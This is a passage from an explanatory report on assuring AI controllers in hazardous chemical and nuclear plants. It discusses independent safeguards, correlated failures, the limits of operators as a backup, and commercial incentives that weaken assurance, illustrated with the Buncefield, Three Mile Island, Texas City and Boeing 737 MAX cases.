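An independent protection system avoids this problem by using its own sensor, logic and valve. For the tank, it could be a float switch at 4.9 m that closes a second inlet valve. Even with its gauge reading 0.5 m low, the filter would give this valve about 1.8 minutes to close before the tank overflowed. Without the filter, an AI that requested 6 m³ a minute would leave the valve only 15 seconds.

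The explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 involved no AI, but it shows how a gauge and an independent switch can both fail. According to *Buncefield*, the joint report by Britain's Health and Safety Executive and Environment Agency, Tank 912 was filling with petrol when its gauge stuck at 3:05 a.m. The control screen then showed a steady level as the petrol kept rising. The gauge's three alarms all depended on the same reading, so none sounded.

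A separate switch higher up the tank should have sounded another alarm and closed the incoming pipelines. Its test lever had to be padlocked in the working position. The supplier had not explained this, and the installers left the padlock off, apparently thinking it was only there to prevent tampering. Without it, the lever could stay in or fall into a position where the switch did not work after a test, so routine testing had helped to create a hidden fault.

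Petrol began to spill at 5:37 a.m. The control screen had a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it. More than 250,000 litres had escaped by the time the vapour exploded, just after 6. The explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days.

The gauge and the switch were different devices, but the same contractor installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the same managers oversaw both. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August without anyone finding out why. According to the Competent Authority, the site relied more on the switch because the gauge was unreliable, and more on the gauge because the switch was often out of action.

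Comparing the expected change in the tank's level with the measured change could have exposed the stuck gauge. For much of the night, the pipeline's flow rate was 550 m³ an hour, enough to add about 9% of the tank's capacity each hour, so the reading should have risen steadily. The gauge system had a function that made this comparison, but JRC, the European Commission's research centre, reports that it was apparently not set up correctly for Tank 912. A learned detector might have been less useful. If developers had trained it on the previous three months of readings and treated them all as normal, the training data would have included 14 cases of a stuck gauge labelled as normal.

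### Why reliabilities can't simply be multiplied

Suppose an AI and its backup each fail on 1% of demands. The chance that both fail is

P(AI fails) × P(backup fails, given that the AI has failed).

If a safeguard and its backup each fail on 1% of demands and their failures are independent, both fail together on 0.01% of demands. But if the same demands defeat both, as with two copies of one model, both fail together on 1% and the backup adds nothing. Testing each safeguard separately cannot distinguish the two situations, because each fails on 1% of demands in either case.

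Two safeguards' failures can be linked even when they share no equipment, because the same demands can be hard for both. An unusually fast runaway, for example, could be hard for an AI that has never seen one and for a relief valve that is barely large enough. Suppose 90% of demands are easy and neither safeguard ever fails on them, while the other 10% are hard and each safeguard fails on a tenth of those. Each safeguard then fails on 1% of all demands. Even if their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all demands, ten times the 0.01% we would get by multiplying their overall failure rates.

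TR 5469 recommends making safeguards different as well as separate. Two learned models, for example, could be built by different teams and use different training data, sensors and types of AI. Different training data won't help if both sets lack the same rare event, so it is usually better to back up an AI with a safeguard based on another principle, such as a pressure limit, than with a second AI. To show that the two are independent, the company also has to check who maintains them, where their power comes from, and what happens to each when the other fails.

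### How much trust an envelope can replace

The best argument for using AI in a hazardous plant is that it needs very little trust inside a proven envelope. If every output that the filter permits is safe, nobody has to explain the AI, estimate its failure probability or predict how it will behave in unfamiliar conditions. The safety case depends on a few lines of arithmetic, a gauge and a valve, which engineers know how to assess, so the AI can be retrained every week without weakening it. This fits the suggestion by CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC that assurance may have to come from the design of the whole system.

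This argument is convincing for a case like the tank, where the hazard is simple, the level is easy to measure and closing the inlet is safe. The regulators also accept that some AI failures may be tolerable if the benefits are large enough. Their example is an AI that takes over work in a glove box, a sealed enclosure for handling radioactive material. The risk that it damages the enclosure may be negligible compared with the benefit of reducing workers' radiation dose.

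The argument is weaker when the safeguards have to act more often, since a rupture becomes six times as likely if the AI upsets the process six times as often. An AI can also use up the safety margin without breaking a limit. Suppose operators used to keep the tank at 3 m, and the AI keeps it at 4.8 m to save energy. If a fault then adds 1 m³ a minute that nobody can control, the level rises 0.1 m a minute, and the tank overflows in two minutes instead of 20. Engineers should therefore record how often the filter intervenes and how close to its limits the plant runs, and treat more frequent interventions or a shrinking margin as a warning.

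Sharing a sensor undermines the argument more seriously. If the AI, the filter and the protection system all use one gauge, a single fault can give all three a wrong reading, and the proof for the filter does not cover that case.

The envelope also protects only against hazards written into it. The tank filter would let an AI add the wrong ingredient if it did so slowly enough. At Louisville, a filter could have enforced the written limit, but the sugar could start to decompose within the normal temperature range. Conventional controllers have the same weakness, but they usually keep to a few familiar ways of running the plant. An AI that searches for savings may try combinations of settings that no operator has used, and the envelope may never have been tested against them.

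Closing the inlet makes the tank safe, but some processes have no single action that makes them safe. Stopping the flow of the slurry described earlier would let it solidify, turning off the stirrer or the coolant can start a runaway reaction in a chemical reactor, and a nuclear reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down. For these processes, engineers have to design a safe sequence of actions and make sure the equipment for it will work after the AI has failed. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC recognise that in some uses conventional equipment may be unable to prevent the consequences of an AI failure. An envelope can't justify those uses, and handing control to an operator helps only if the operator has enough time and understands what has gone wrong.

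## Operators as the backup for AI

Many of the AI projects described so far rely partly on people to catch the AI's mistakes. Evonik's operators review each recommendation, and staff at Yokkaichi can stop the controller. Human supervision can make up for weak assurance of the AI only if the person can recognise a mistake and correct it in time.

Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, stress the difference between two kinds of oversight. A human in the loop has to approve an action before the AI can carry it out. A human on the loop supervises an AI that acts by itself, and can override it. If the operator does nothing, an action that needs approval does not go ahead, though the plant's condition may worsen in the meantime. An AI that acts by itself continues unless the operator overrides it, so safety depends on how quickly the operator responds.

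### The time an intervention takes

To intervene, an operator has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do and act. *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants* (Cho and Lee, 2026) lists typical errors at similar stages. Suppose an AI controller makes a mistake that will rupture a vessel in 10 minutes, and an operator needs the times below.

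| Stage | Time needed | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| **Noticing** | 4 minutes | Missing an important alarm among many, or misjudging a faulty sensor |
| **Diagnosing** | 5 minutes | Confusing one cause with another |
| **Deciding** | Almost none | Misjudging how much time is left |
| **Acting** | 3 minutes | Skipping a step or using the wrong control |

The operator makes no errors but finishes after 12 minutes, two minutes too late. The real deadline is even earlier because the plant takes time to respond. If the vessel needs two minutes to cool after the valve opens, the operator has only eight. At Louisville, 13 of the 18 minutes before the explosion had passed by the time the reactor's image turned red on the control screen.

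Suppose the company adds a conventional alarm that cuts the first stage to one minute, so that the total averages 9 minutes. If the total follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 minutes, the operator will be late about a quarter of the time, even when the plant responds at once. The operator then reduces the risk by a factor of four, which is less than the factor of ten that a company may claim for a safeguard in an ordinary control system.

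An AI diagnosis could save more time. If it cut the second stage from 5 minutes to 1 in the original case, the total would be 8 minutes. But if the diagnosis is wrong, the operator applies the wrong remedy and has 2 minutes left for a new diagnosis and a second attempt, which together take 8. An AI that upset the plant by misreading its condition is also likely to misdiagnose the upset, so its advice is least reliable when the operator has to act as its backup.

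Operators can respond faster if they don't have to diagnose the problem. They might take a minute or two to carry out a rule such as "shut down whenever this alarm sounds." But a protection system can carry out a rule that simple in seconds. Operators are more useful for problems that develop over hours and have no prepared response.

### What automation leaves to people

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a plant can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. To take over, an operator needs practised skills and up-to-date knowledge of what the plant is doing. Operators who only watch the plant lose both, because both come from running it.

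Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research showing that people can't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. And if a company installed a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator is poorly placed to judge whether a particular decision is right. She concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

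Her argument applies more strongly to learned models. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC point out that reactor operators can memorise conventional logic circuits and readily tell when one isn't working, but they can't do that with a neural network.

Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, asks whether people who have only ever monitored a nuclear plant will be able to intervene. This problem differs from fading skills because these operators would never have learned the skills. At Yokkaichi, operators set the two valves by hand for years before the AI took over, but new recruits may never do so. A plant's first years with AI could therefore be safer than its later ones, even if the AI doesn't change, because the first operators still know how to run the plant without it.

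The handover is often badly timed. In *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), psychologists at the US nuclear regulator, describe long periods of low engagement followed by a sudden spike in mental workload when something goes wrong. They expect this pattern to be more pronounced in advanced reactors. A learned controller could make the timing worse by compensating for a growing fault, and so hiding it, until the controller's valve is fully open. If the fault causes harm in 10 minutes and the controller hides it for the first 7, the operator has 3 minutes to respond, and the plant is already in an unusual state. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* reports that, with less extensive automation, people who had a higher workload or were more tired than others made more mistakes when they took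 back control.

### Trusting AI too much or too little

People who rely too much on automation follow bad advice, or miss problems because the software didn't flag them. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) cites simulator studies in which pilots shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, after saying they would not. It also cites an experiment in which accurate AI advice raised doctors' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Explaining the biased advice made no significant difference.

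On those figures, AI would help on average if fewer than about a fifth of its recommendations were flawed. But that average is a poor guide for a plant, because the flawed recommendations may be concentrated in the few emergencies that matter most. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a similar result from an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 nurses monitored patients remotely. Accurate predictions helped them, and inaccurate ones were linked to bad decisions.

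People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 1,592 members of the American public with cadets at the US Military Academy. The public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed incorrect advice. These rates are shares of all trials, so they depend partly on how often the advice was wrong. The cadets' training may have made them more sceptical of bad advice but does not seem to have made them more willing to take good advice.

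Experienced operators may be less prone to over-reliance than these experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of over-reliance in nine studies and none in four others. The evidence was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs, perhaps because many of the other participants had no reason to check the AI carefully. But a short experiment can't reproduce months of working with an AI that is nearly always right. Stein warns that the most serious failures of a 95% accurate tool may come after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

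*Trusting the Tool* (2026) reviews research which found that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically if they have to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone. In a plant, "the coolant flow has halved, see gauge 12" is therefore a better explanation than a paragraph of plausible reasoning.

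### Misleading indications and too many alarms

Operators can also fail because the plant's instruments mislead them. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light in the control room went out, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Another instrument showed a rising water level in the tank that regulates the coolant's pressure, so the operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor actually had too little water, and about half its core melted.

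More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, with nothing to separate the important ones from the rest. The heat of the pipe beyond the valve was a clue that didn't depend on the light, but a small leak had kept that pipe hot for weeks, so the operators were used to high readings there. The water kept escaping for more than two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve.

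An AI adviser that received the same signal would have had the same false information about the valve, though it might have given more weight to the hot pipe. AI could also help with alarm floods by picking out the alarms that matter. But it could filter out one the operators need, and they are unlikely to look for an alarm they never saw.

### Experiments with AI support

Few experiments have tested AI support with people at the controls of a plant. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues ran the most useful one, reported in *Managing the unexpected* (2025). They recruited 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant, and analysed the results of 87. One group had basic alarms and paper procedures. The second also had prioritised alarms, the third had those and on-screen procedures, and the fourth had all of this plus an AI that detected faults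 early, explained the possible consequences and listed the steps to take.

Each participant faced three faults. In the first two, pressure in a methanol tank was falling, and the operator had to restore it by adjusting the nitrogen supply or switching to a backup. In the third, a cooling fault set off a flood of alarms. Only a worker in the plant could repair it, so the control-room operator had to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes.

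| Support added | Two simpler faults | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| **Prioritised alarms** | Little difference | Fewer errors |
| **On-screen procedures** | Faster response to one fault | No significant change in errors |
| **AI advice** | Faster reaction and recovery | No significant change in speed or errors |

With AI advice, operators reacted and recovered significantly faster in both simpler faults and set off fewer alarms. In the second fault, they also adjusted the pump more accurately. The minutes saved could keep a simple fault from becoming a serious one. But in the alarm flood, where operators needed help most, the only significant change with AI advice was that they acknowledged more alarms. Conventional alarm prioritisation, which needs no AI, was the only addition that significantly reduced errors there.

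AI advice did not significantly change the error rate in any of the three scenarios. This is weak evidence that the advice makes no difference, because each group had only 21 people. If AI advice had cut the error rate from 30% to 15%, an experiment of this size would have detected the change only about one time in five. None of the scenarios tested what operators do when the advice is wrong, so the results don't show whether operators would be a good backup for the AI.

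*Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) estimates how often people make mistakes in a digital control room. It examined screen layouts and procedures, not AI advice. Participants made 22 errors in 518 tasks, or 4.25%, and individual rates ranged from 2.33% to 6.98%. Some clicked the wrong button and others copied a value incorrectly. If an emergency response required ten such tasks and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be about 35%, although operators would notice and correct some errors.

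In October 2026, Nuclearn and the simulator company GSE Solutions announced plans that include AI-assisted decision support for operators, according to Halldale's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators*. The announcement includes no test results.

### The nuclear regulators' questions

CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that if an AI usually works well, people may stop monitoring it, and then they are no longer an effective backup. They want developers to consider six questions:

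- How much does the operator need to know about the system?
- How do people monitor the AI's performance?
- How does the AI monitor itself?
- How does the operator or the AI recognise that a person needs to intervene?
- How does control pass between them?
- After a person has taken over, when and how can the AI have control back?

The fourth question is the hardest for a learned model. An AI that doesn't recognise unfamiliar conditions won't alert the operator to them, so either a separate alarm must do so or the operator must be paying attention. The last question is easy to overlook. If an operator stabilises the plant and returns control while conditions are still outside the training data, the AI may repeat its mistake. A company could require someone to establish why the AI failed before it resumes control, but then operators must be able to run the plant without it for hours or days.

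### When human review is a real safeguard

A company can check whether human reviewers have enough time by adding the duration of the four stages, based on slow responses in simulator trials instead of averages, to the plant's response time. It can then compare the total with the time the fastest credible accident would take. An engineer with three days to review a work order will usually have enough time, but an operator supervising a controller that can cause harm in 10 minutes may not. Cho and Lee's proposed display would help operators judge urgency by estimating the time left before the reactor trips, but their paper describes the design and does not report a trial with operators.

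An operator reviewing the AI's output also needs information that doesn't come through the AI. If they see only the AI's summary, or rely on the same stuck gauge as the AI, the review adds little.

Operators need the authority to refuse the AI's advice or stop the AI without asking permission. Calling for permission first, as operators did at Yokkaichi, would lose valuable minutes in a fast upset. This authority can be hard to preserve, because most refusals will prove unnecessary. Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous. An operator who catches 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly refuses 5% of the others will make about 60 needless refusals for every dangerous recommendation caught. If managers judge operators by how often their refusals prove right, operators will learn to stop refusing.

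Finally, operators need to practice working without the AI and catching its mistakes. Simulators are the obvious place for both, and Three Mile Island fundamentally changed how the nuclear industry uses them. Stein reports that training with deliberate automation failures works better than only warning people that failures are possible. Bye suggests what he calls a wild idea, an assistant that randomly gives operators good and bad advice to keep them alert. This would be dangerous in a working control room but could be useful in a simulator.

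Nuclearn and GSE also plan to let instructors create training scenarios by describing them to an AI. That could give operators more varied practice, but if similar models generate both the scenarios and the advice given to operators, the same fault could be missing from both.

Simulator tests can also show how far a company can rely on operators to catch the AI's mistakes. To claim with 95% confidence that operators miss fewer than one mistake in ten, the company would need them to catch 29 in a row in unannounced, representative tests. It would have to repeat the tests as staff change and skills fade. A company that can't spare operators for the tests, perhaps because it bought the AI to make up for a staff shortage, should not count on them as a backup.

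## Commercial incentives to deploy with weak assurance

Most of the evidence described so far costs money. Tests take months, independent safeguards need maintenance, and operators can't run the plant while they practise in a simulator. The company pays for all of it, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the company whom an accident would otherwise have harmed. A company acting rationally can therefore buy less assurance than society would want.

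### A worked example

Suppose an AI system earns a plant's owner $2 million a year. Without assurance, it adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that does $50 billion of harm. The owner would bear $1 billion of that, and other people the rest. Assurance costs $1 million a year and removes the added risk. These numbers are illustrative.

The expected cost of the accident is its probability multiplied by the harm, which comes to $5 million a year for society as a whole but only $0.1 million for the owner.

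| | Yearly value to the owner | Yearly value to society, including the owner |
|---|---|---|
| **Deploy without assurance** | 2 − 0.1 = $1.9 million | 2 − 5 = −$3 million |
| **Deploy with assurance** | 2 − 1 = $1 million | 2 − 1 = $1 million |
| **Don't deploy** | 0 | 0 |

Skipping assurance makes the owner $0.9 million a year better off and society $4 million worse off. This can happen even when the owner is not reckless and judges the risk correctly.

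If p is the added chance of an accident, L is the owner's loss and c is the cost of assurance, the owner gains from assurance only when

p × L > c.

For society, the total harm replaces L. Any one of these changes would make assurance worth buying for the owner:

- the owner's share of the harm rises above $10 billion;
- the added chance of an accident rises above 1 in 1,000;
- assurance costs less than $100,000 a year;
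- the unassured AI also causes more than $0.9 million a year of ordinary losses, such as lost production.

The result also reverses for society if the added chance is below 1 in 50,000, because assurance then costs more than the harm it prevents. If assurance removes only part of the added risk, it has to remove more than 80%, or society would be better off without the AI.

In practice, nobody knows the added chance, because no accepted method can put a failure probability on a learned model. Part of the $1 million would pay for finding out. An owner who guesses that the chance is one in a million will see even less reason to spend the money.

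### Who pays for an accident

A company can't pay out more than it has. If a chemical company is worth $1 billion, an accident that does $50 billion of harm costs its shareholders no more than one that does $1 billion.

The US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped, before any accident, what nuclear reactor owners could owe the public, partly to encourage private investment. The NRC's July 2025 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* gives the current amounts.

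| Source of compensation | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Private insurance** | $500 million per site | The site's insurer |
| **Shared pool** | About $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or $15 billion | All reactor owners, after an accident |
| **Surcharge on the pool** | Up to about $7.9 million per reactor | All reactor owners |
| **Anything further** | No fixed amount | Congress decides |

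Owners pay no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year into the pool, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), and the Act does not specify where money beyond the liability limit would come from. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Operators' Third Party Liability Amounts and Financial Security Limits* (2026) lists the limits that other countries set.

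If an accident caused $50 billion of harm to the public, the owner of a single reactor would pay about $166 million of it, spread over more than six years. The insurer and the other owners would pay about $16 billion. Nobody has a fixed duty to pay the remaining $34 billion.

The owner would also lose the reactor, which can matter much more. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the cost of the two newest US reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, at about $35 billion, or $17.5 billion each. For an owner who stood to lose that much, the added risk in the worked example would mean an expected loss of at least $1.75 million a year, so the owner would buy the assurance out of self-interest. Construction cost is only a rough guide to a reactor's value to its owner, and a reactor near the end of its life may be worth far less. The incentive to skimp on assurance is therefore probably stronger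 at old plants than at new ones.

Nuclear law also channels liability to the operator. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* lists strict and exclusive liability among the principles behind most nuclear liability laws. "Strict" means that victims don't have to prove the operator was at fault, and "exclusive" means that they can't claim from anyone else. The Congressional Research Service (2018) explains that US reactor owners must assume all liability for nuclear damages that courts award to the public.

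Holding the plant operator liable helps victims, who don't have to work out whether a pump, a programmer or a control-room worker was at fault. It also gives the operator a reason to check what it buys. But the vendor of an AI controller knows most about its weaknesses and may owe the public nothing if the controller fails. The operator can try to make the vendor share the cost by contract, but a start-up couldn't pay billions of dollars.

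Investors can take liability seriously even when the law should protect them. nuclear-news' *US and Japan clash over meltdown liability in $40bn nuclear power deal* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times article, reports that Japanese lenders to a US reactor project feared they might be liable for a meltdown. US officials had told them they would not be, but had not put this in writing. According to this account, the lenders wanted someone else to bear the cost of a meltdown, though their worry could have led them to demand a safer plant instead.

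Liability gives a plant less reason to exceed the rules if following them is a complete defence. US appeals courts disagree about whether it is, and the Supreme Court declined to settle it in May 2026. Three regional circuits protect nuclear licensees that meet federal requirements, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026). The Eighth Circuit lets people sue under state standards of care even if the licensee complied. Reactor owners must waive most of their defences after a severe release, so the disagreement probably matters most for smaller releases.

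### What buyers can't see

A plant owner who wants a properly assured controller may not be able to tell whether a vendor is selling one. Suppose the owner would pay an extra $1.5 million a year for such a controller, which costs the vendor an extra $1 million a year to supply. If only half the controllers sold as assured really are, a buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most an extra $0.75 million a year for the label. A careful vendor then loses at least $0.25 million a year on each sale, while a careless one collects up to $0.75 million a year without doing the assurance work. As careful vendors leave the market, buyers will pay even less for the label.

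Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, report on a workshop with people from government, research and five sectors, including energy and water but not chemicals. They found that many infrastructure companies lack the expertise that AI requires, and that smaller ones are especially short of money, data and staff. It was also often unclear who inside a company was responsible for AI risk, which one participant called a "hot potato" that executives toss to each other. Without someone responsible for the risk, no one has a budget for checking the vendor's claims.

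Buyers of AI for plants have little public information to judge it by, because the public accounts of Yokkaichi and NIVA leave out intervention counts and error rates. A buyer could insist on seeing these figures before signing a contract. A large company like Aramco can probably get them, but a small plant with no AI specialist may not know what to ask for.

### Competition, staff shortages and demand for power

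Suppose ten plants sell the same chemical and all of them skip the assurance in the worked example. Competition forces the owners to pass the savings on to customers, so they are no richer, but the chance of an accident at one of the ten rises to about 1 in 1,000 a year. An owner who starts paying for assurance again will spend $1 million a year more than each of the other nine, so all ten might prefer a rule that requires everyone to pay for it.

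Vendors also compete, often to be first. ENEOS and Borouge announced a "world's first" and an "industry-first". A vendor that spends another year on testing may lose that claim to a rival.

When a plant is short of experienced operators, AI that can do their work becomes more valuable but harder to assure, because those operators are also the people best able to test it. If the company then lets some of them go, it also loses people who could take over if the AI fails.

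Data centres' demand for electricity makes delays more expensive for nuclear plants. Mondaq's *Nuclear Industry Kicks Off 2026 With Major Public And Private Sector Announcements* (2026) describes Meta's agreement to buy power from existing reactors and pay for upgrades that would add 433 megawatts at three plants. Google has agreed to buy power from a closed plant in Iowa that its owner will restart. The extra 433 megawatts would bring in about $10 million a month if the power sold for $33.74 per megawatt-hour, which Pielke gives as the average cost of generating nuclear power in the US in 2024. If AI could finish the licensing documents for such an upgrade a month sooner, a manager would find it hard to spend that month checking them. Government deadlines and subsidies can add to the pressure. None of this shows that anyone has deployed AI without adequate checks because of data centres,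 and most of the power in these deals won't arrive until the 2030s.

### Years without an accident

A company that deploys AI without adequate assurance will probably never have an accident because of it. If the AI adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, a plant has a 99.8% chance of running for 20 years without such an accident. Even if all 94 operating US reactors carried the same added risk, there would be a 91% chance that none of them had such an accident in a decade.

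By the zero-failure bound, those 940 reactor-years would show only that the added chance is probably below about 1 in 300 a year, a limit more than 30 times the rate in the example. They would still look like an excellent record, so if a manager had cancelled the assurance budget, a colleague who objected would have only a calculation to set against ten good years.

### Cost-cutting before the Texas City explosion

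The explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 involved no machine learning, but investigators documented in unusual detail the spending decisions that came before it. While restarting a distillation tower, operators pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours without letting any out. The level indicator showed the level falling while the tower overfilled, and a separate high-level alarm did not sound. Liquid escaped through the relief valves and shot out of a stack that had no flare to burn it off. The explosion killed 15 contractors, injured 180 people and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion, and 43,000 local people had to stay indoors.

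The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) concluded that cost-cutting, failure to invest and production pressure from BP's executives had impaired safety at the refinery. Maintenance spending fell 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under the previous owner, Amoco. BP called for a 25% budget cut in 1999 and another cut for 2005, although the site's manager got part of the second reversed. The central training department shrank from 28 people to eight. The refinery made more than $1 billion in profit in 2004.

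In 2002, BP made a decision like the one in the worked example. Engineers designing a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough for this unit too. A smaller line would save $150,000. The refinery manager's instruction was to "bank the savings in 99.999 percent of the cases", and BP never connected the unit.

Ignoring the other costs of connecting the unit, saving $150,000 at the risk of a $1.5 billion loss made sense only if connecting it had less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of preventing such an accident. The chance was almost certainly higher, since the stack had eight serious releases of flammable material in the years before the explosion. The decision was therefore bad for BP as well as for the people near the stack.

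The worked example can't explain that, because it assumes an owner who weighs every loss correctly. In practice, managers make the decisions, and they may have left before the loss occurs. CSB quotes consultants who surveyed the refinery's staff shortly before the explosion. They reported that injuries and budgets counted for or against managers while they were still in the job. Putting off spending on equipment was more acceptable, because the consequences might come later, "on someone else's watch".

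Bonuses had a similar effect. In 2003, the refinery dropped the completion of process-safety tasks from its bonus formula. The share of these tasks completed on time fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the decline to the new formula.

A good record on minor accidents also misled BP executives, who considered stepping in at Texas City but decided not to because injury rates had improved. Those rates mostly reflect falls, cuts and burns, and are little help in predicting whether a tower will overflow. In more than three-quarters of the tower's startups over the previous five years, the liquid had risen above the indicator's range, but nobody had treated this as a warning.

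BP disputed the conclusion about budgets. A company spokesperson said BP's own inquiry did not identify funding decisions as root causes, according to *CSB*, an EHS Today news report on the investigation. But BP's internal reviews from 2002 had linked the refinery's poor condition to a decade of reduced maintenance spending, which makes the investigators' account more convincing.

### Commercial pressure and the Boeing 737 MAX

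Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one faulty sensor misreported the aircraft's angle to the airflow. MCAS followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning. The fullest account of the commercial pressure behind MCAS is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, but many of its findings rest on Boeing's own documents.

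Boeing was racing to compete with a new Airbus model. Managers kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and Boeing rewarded the chief project engineer with stock options for keeping to schedule. To save money, the company cut 2,000 hours of work from retesting the aircraft's electronics. It also rejected a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of the cost and partly because pilots might have needed simulator training, which Boeing wanted its customers to avoid.

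The same concern affected how Boeing described MCAS. Staff noted in the minutes of a 2013 meeting that calling it a new function might lead to "a greater certification and training impact", so they planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. Boeing later got the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' manual. Airlines that didn't know about the system had little chance to ask for better assurance of it. An AI vendor could be similarly tempted to describe a retrained model as a routine update, because a new model would need new tests.

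The FAA had delegated much of its checking to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator's interests. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39% of respondents said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. One employee in this role asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing still delivered the aircraft with that weakness. In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of MCAS and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the employees representing the FAA knew of the test pilot's finding, but none reported it to the agency.

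Plants could run into the same problem if a vendor's employees, or consultants who depend on the vendor for work, assess its AI. Even a formally independent assessor can worry about displeasing whoever pays them.

### Evidence about industrial AI itself

Texas City and the 737 MAX show that commercial pressure can weaken the assurance of conventional systems. There is little direct evidence that it has done so for AI in chemical or nuclear plants. No public investigation or survey has apparently found that a company in either industry knowingly skipped assurance of an AI system to save money. This isn't very reassuring, because few learned models are yet used where they could cause an accident, and a company that had skipped assurance would be unlikely to announce it.

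Some of the available evidence suggests that companies have been cautious. Crichton and colleagues reviewed published uses of AI in finance, water and energy and found no explicit example of generative AI monitoring or controlling physical equipment. Companies made only limited use of older kinds of AI for this purpose, in part because they feared causing errors in critical systems. Microsoft, which sells AI, funded the workshop, but this finding does not obviously serve its interests. The review dates from 2024, and learned controllers have since spread a little further, including at the Fadhili gas plant.

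### What favours caution

Outages are expensive, especially at nuclear plants, where most costs continue when the reactor stops. US reactors ran at 92% of their maximum possible output in 2024. Based on Pielke's figures, a 1,000-megawatt reactor with average generating costs has to earn about $810,000 a day to break even. The owner in the worked example would be better off paying for assurance if unassured AI caused a little over one extra day of outage a year.

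Owners pay for an outage out of that year's budget, so they have a strong incentive to remove faults that would stop the plant every few years. But the fear of outages gives them no reason to look for evidence about an accident that might happen once in 10,000 years.

Insurers also have money at stake. US reactor owners must buy the $500 million of liability cover described above, and the NRC requires at least another $1.06 billion of insurance to stabilise and clean up the site. If the insurers knew the added risk in the worked example exactly, they would raise the two premiums by a total of about $156,000 a year. That is much less than the $1 million cost of assurance, because the insurers' losses are capped too. Insurers could have more influence by refusing cover until the owner produced evidence. The owner could not easily go elsewhere, because the NRC says only one pool writes the liability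 insurance and only one company offers the site insurance.

The shared pool gives other reactor owners a larger stake. American Nuclear Insurers, which runs the pool, collects the money from them only after an accident. If one reactor had an accident, the owners of the other 94 would together pay up to $15.6 billion. At a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of paying the full amount, their expected cost is about $1.56 million a year, which is more than the assurance would cost. As a group, they would gain from making the plant buy it, even though the plant's owner would not.

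Reactor owners can apply that pressure through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the US industry set up after Three Mile Island. The institute sends teams of experienced staff to evaluate its members' plants. These reviewers can see things that an outside buyer or insurer can't, but they would need to know enough about AI to question a vendor's claims. The institute also helped to develop NIVA, so it may have to evaluate how plants use a product that it supports.

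Reputation matters most to companies that expect to stay in business for a long time. The 737 MAX was Boeing's best-selling aircraft, and it had been out of service for 18 months when the House committee published its findings. A nuclear accident can damage the whole industry, including owners who did nothing wrong. But reputation depends on what outsiders can see, and they can see little difference between weak and strong assurance at a plant until something goes wrong.

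The best sign that these incentives work is that nuclear operators have decided to keep learned models away from power-reactor controls. They may also have decided this because AI could add little, since conventional controllers already hold a large reactor steady. The incentives would face a harder test at a small reactor that could make a profit only by replacing most of its control-room staff with AI.

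## How regulation can weaken or strengthen assurance

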